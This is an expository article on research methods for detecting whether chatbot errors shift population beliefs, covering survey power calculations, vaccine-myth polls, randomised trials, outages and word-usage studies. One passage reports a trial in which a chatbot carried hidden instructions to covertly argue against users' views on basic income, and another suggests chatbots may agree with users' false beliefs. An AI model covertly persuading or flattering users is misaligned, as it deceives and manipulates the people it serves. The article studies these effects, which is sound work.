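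A shift across a whole population is likely to be small. Luettgau and colleagues found in a national survey that 13 per cent of eligible UK voters had used a chatbot to look for political information in the week before the 2024 election. If a chatbot's error gave 8 in every 100 of those people a new false belief, the share of all eligible voters who held it would rise by only about 1 percentage point.

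To compare two groups in which the shares holding a belief are *p*₁ and *p*₂, a study needs

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent limit on the risk of mistaking chance for a real shift. The 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift (80 per cent power). For a shift from 50 to 51 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4999/0.0001, or about 39,200 people in each group. A 2-point shift would take about 9,800 per group, but many opinion polls question only one or two thousand people in total.

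A rise of one percentage point is easier to detect when a belief is rare, because the share of people who hold it varies much less from one sample to the next. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent takes about 2,300 people per group.

Asking each person about many known AI errors also helps. With *m* questions, the number of people needed to detect an average shift of 1 point falls to roughly

39,200 × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]/*m*

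where *r* is the correlation between one person's errors on different questions. With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.05, about 2,900 people per group are enough. If the correlation were zero, it would take only 980.

The questions are also a sample. Suppose the true shift averages 1 point but varies between questions with a standard deviation of 3 points. To show that AI errors in general, not just the 40 on the list, shift beliefs, researchers would need at least 70 questions, however many people answered them.

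Somebody therefore has to collect AI errors systematically and soon after they appear, because developers keep replacing the models. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began doing something similar in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models, then assess the answers. If they asked after publication, a chatbot that searches the web could find the fact-check and repeat it. They have recorded several errors, including chatbots wrongly placing footage in Iran or Israel. A drift study would also have to ask each question many times, to separate a model's consistent errors from unlucky guesses.

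### Repeated surveys with scored questions

Surveys can cover a whole country for years, but people choose whether to use AI, so users and non-users may differ in other ways. A poll by the US health research organisation KFF (2026) illustrates the problem. In May 2026, KFF asked 2,480 adults about four false vaccine claims. Of those who used AI for health advice at least once a week, 35 per cent thought it probably or definitely true that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine has been proven to cause autism, compared with 20 per cent of those who never used AI for health advice. The link remained after KFF allowed for age, race, education and party.

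This may be closer to the opposite of what drift predicts, even though it looks like drift. KFF did not record what the chatbots told people. If they mostly gave the expert view, that the vaccine doesn't cause autism, drift would predict that their users were better informed than other people. A more likely explanation is that people who distrust doctors look for advice elsewhere. People who used social media for health advice every week were about as likely to believe the claim (37 per cent), and people without a health provider they trusted were also more likely to believe vaccine myths. Some chatbots may also have agreed with users who already believed the claim.

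KFF had asked about the same myths in earlier polls, so we can also look at trends:

| False claim | Earlier share saying "definitely false" (%) | Share in May 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA vaccines can change your DNA | 24 (April 2025) | 31 |
| The measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles | 38 (March 2024) | 44 |
| Covid-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus | 47 (June 2023) | 39 |

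Views on the MMR claim hardly changed. Meanwhile, the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in 2026, according to the Pew Research Center. If chatbots had a strong effect on these beliefs, it didn't move them all in the same direction. The polls could not have detected a weak effect, since KFF surveyed only between about 1,300 and 2,500 people each time.

A better survey would follow the same people for several years and ask the leading chatbots the same questions in each round. Researchers could then check whether people changed their minds after they started using AI, and whether they adopted the chatbots' answers.

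### Trials that give people AI or take it away

Trials test for cause by randomly choosing who gets the AI. They are now common enough that AI companies and governments use them in decisions. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call them "human uplift studies", but they usually measure task performance rather than beliefs.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to a test of drift. They built a chatbot with web search and voice chat, and 3,160 registered voters used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some users' version had hidden instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everybody, whenever the conversation allowed. The other users had the ordinary version.

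The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about a 1 percentage point change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment. At the end of the trial, some users of the ordinary version had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view. That conversation moved their opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that UBI seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage mentions. But rarity wasn't the whole explanation, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations among people who did receive the arguments, and people whose conversations gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded.

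These results make it less likely that a chatbot's slant spreads to people who haven't asked about the subject. We can learn little from them about people who ask a factual question and accept the answer. Whether the government should pay a basic income also has no correct answer, so responses can't be scored for accuracy. The trial was too small to establish whether there was a 1-point shift, since the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7. A trial with the same design would need about 37,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of that size.

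Giving people false answers for months would be unethical. A developer could instead correct a list of known errors for a random half of its users, compare the two halves over the next few months, and then correct the errors for the rest. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are in the best position to run trials, but they also suggest that outsiders could use a browser extension that alters what a chatbot shows its user.

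Agarwal and Sen (2026) have built a similar extension for Google, which removes the AI summaries (AI Overviews) from search results. More than 1,000 people installed it in early 2026, according to ProMarket, and the researchers randomly chose who would see the summaries over the next two weeks. They were studying how the summaries affect searching and visits to other websites, but a quiz at the end could also have tested beliefs. Two weeks is probably too short to show a change in beliefs, though. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found summaries on about 18 per cent of searches, so few people would see a wrong summary on any particular question in that time.

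Researchers can also pay people to stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 625 regular ChatGPT users agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, some for one day and others for two weeks. The study measured their social lives. Such a break is a poor test of drift because people keep beliefs they have already absorbed. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, participants retained more than a third of the effect of a persuasive conversation after a month.

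Several trials measure the accuracy of people's beliefs, and in most of them accuracy improves when the AI is right. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalised AI replies moved their ratings of true and false statements 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 for a control group. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

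*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks. They judged claims more accurately with an AI's help, but their accuracy on new claims without its help declined steadily. The AI had told them nothing about those claims, so they were not adopting its errors. They may have been losing the habit of checking, which would make later errors harder to catch.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also tested the effect of wrong answers, using 30 questions about science, logic and probability. An AI argued for an assigned answer on five of them. Depending on the participant's group, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong on the first four, and the researchers then measured how much people relied on it for the fifth. Like the invented table above, this design could distinguish between learning from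 the AI's correct answers and learning from its errors, but over a few conversations rather than several years.

### Bans, outages and staggered releases

Sometimes a government or a technical fault cuts off many people's access to AI at once. From 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the ban immediately cut the productivity of software developers in Italy by 8.7 per cent.

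Estimates of this kind tend to be too low, as *Beyond Code* explains, because the ban made no difference to people who got round it or had never used ChatGPT. Suppose one person in ten used ChatGPT and half of them found a way round the block. If the ban changed a certain belief in 20 per cent of the people it did cut off, the national figure would change by

0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 percentage point

and detecting that would take tens of thousands of people. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) pointed out at the time that nobody had reliable data on how widely people used ChatGPT, so researchers couldn't even correct the estimate. A month without ChatGPT also does little to undo what people learned from it earlier.

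Outages are more frequent, and their timing is close to random. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI failures, lists 5,868 separate incidents across 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026. Outages usually last a few hours, which is too short to change most beliefs, but they could help to check the surveys. Some people probably ask a chatbot for answers while filling in an online questionnaire. If scores fall whenever ChatGPT is down, the survey has been measuring ChatGPT's answers as well as the respondents' own knowledge.

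New products often reach some countries before others. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in 2024 and began doing so in the European Union in early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) uses this delay to study visits to Wikipedia, comparing about half a million English articles with their German versions and a similar number with their French ones.

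The same approach could work for beliefs. If a false answer became 3 points more common in the United States and 1 point more common in Germany, the estimated effect would be 2 points, assuming that the two countries would otherwise have changed equally. That assumption is doubtful in an American election year, at least for political questions. Researchers would also need answers to the same scored questions from people in both countries before the American release, and it is too late to collect those now.

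### Distinctive errors and distinctive words

If a mistake is odd enough, we can be fairly sure where it came from. A person who mentions bixonimania as a real disease must have got the idea, directly or through others, from the invented papers. Detecting rare errors also takes smaller samples. But an odd error is a poor guide to ordinary ones, and a phrase in print doesn't prove that its author believed it.

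In the most thorough study of this sort, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked whether people had begun to talk like ChatGPT. They compared human writing with ChatGPT-edited versions of it, and scored each word by how much more often it appeared in the edited versions. "Delve" ranked at or near the top for the early models. The researchers then searched for the high-scoring words in podcasts, using software to pick out unscripted conversation, because a speaker reading from a script might be reading text written by ChatGPT.

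To estimate how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT, they used *synthetic control*. They found a weighted mix of other words whose combined frequency had closely matched that word's frequency before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They treated any gap that opened afterwards as an estimate of ChatGPT's effect. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44 per cent more common than its comparison mix between 13 and 18 months after the release.

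Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis using 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release date, they found no such rise on average. They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used a particular word, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When people later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent.

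This is good evidence that a chatbot can shift a habit across a population towards its own, but it isn't evidence of drift, because "delve" isn't a mistake. People also have reasons to resist a false claim that they don't have for a harmless word. Even the change in vocabulary partly reversed. By the end of the data, "delve" had fallen 15 per cent below its comparison mix in science and technology podcasts, after newer models arrived and many people came to see the word as a sign of AI writing.

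Yakura and colleagues ranked 3,535 words by ChatGPT's preference for them and found that use of the top-ranked words had increased most. Researchers could apply the same method to beliefs by ranking several hundred false answers by how consistently a model gives them, then checking whether belief in the top-ranked answers grew most. The obstacle is that, although podcasts recorded people's words for years before ChatGPT, nobody was recording what people believed on hundreds of suitable questions.

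### Variety in WildChat messages

To look for signs of lock-in, Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. They had about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year, and removed about 98,000, most of which looked like automated use. They could not observe beliefs directly, so they measured the variety of ideas in users' messages.

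A language model extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and a program arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups nearer the trunk. The diversity of a set of messages is then

*D* = 1 − log(average of *T*/*S*)/log *T*

where *T* is the number of concepts in the whole tree and *S* is the size of the smallest branch containing both of two concepts picked at random from the messages. Suppose the tree has a million concepts and every pair shares a branch of 1,000. *T*/*S* is then 1,000 and *D* is 0.5. If the pairs share nothing but the trunk, *D* is 1, and if all the concepts are identical it is 0.

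Qiu and colleagues then examined the three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences on people's messages change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates suggests that the new version caused it. Economists call this method a *regression kink design*. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, the trend in diversity bent downwards at all three switches, and diversity stayed below its earlier trend.

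Other results were mixed. Over the whole year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5, perhaps because people were finding new uses for the model. On one alternative measure, diversity rose after one of the switches, though chance could explain that. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues aren't certain why the drops occurred and want randomised trials to find out.

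Even a clear fall in diversity would not establish drift, because beliefs can become less varied and more accurate at the same time. Messages also show what people ask about, which may not be what they believe. Someone who asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism might believe they do, doubt it, or be writing a school essay.

### Disputed answers, mistaken experts and missing non-users

On questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a country should pay a basic income, researchers can measure a change of opinion but not drift. They can still check the accuracy of the factual beliefs people rely on, such as what the policy would cost. They can also ask people to forecast the unemployment rate a year ahead and later compare the forecasts with the actual rate. Nobody can claim that the researchers chose that answer to suit their theory.

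Mistaken experts are harder to deal with, because researchers usually get their answer key from experts. In 1980, researchers would have marked people wrong for saying that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and if a chatbot had talked those people out of it, their scores would have risen. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing questions whose answers depend more on counts and measurements than on expert judgement. They can also keep people's original answers so that others can rescore them when knowledge changes.

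People who don't use AI are also becoming harder to find, because many who avoid chatbots still read AI answers in search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that more than 2 billion people now come across Google's AI summaries, that the summaries appeared for 65 per cent of searches phrased as questions, and that many readers may not realise a machine wrote them. Someone who says in a survey that they never use AI may have read hundreds of its answers, and may hear others from friends.

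This contamination makes drift look smaller than it is. If an error spreads to an extra 5 per cent of users and, through search results and conversation, to an extra 4 per cent of supposed non-users, comparing the groups shows an effect of only 1 percentage point.

One solution is to compare people who use different chatbots, which doesn't require finding anyone who avoids AI. If hotel guests who ask one chatbot get an answer of fifteen minutes for the walk and those who ask another get thirty, the two groups' beliefs should come to differ in the same way. Grok's users may differ from ChatGPT's in politics and much else, but those differences are unlikely to match the two models' errors across a hundred unrelated questions.

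The comparison fails when every chatbot makes the same mistake, which is also when drift would be most serious. Researchers would then have to compare people's beliefs with what they were before the models appeared. It is too late to do this for models already in use, but researchers could still record what people believe before developers release the next ones.
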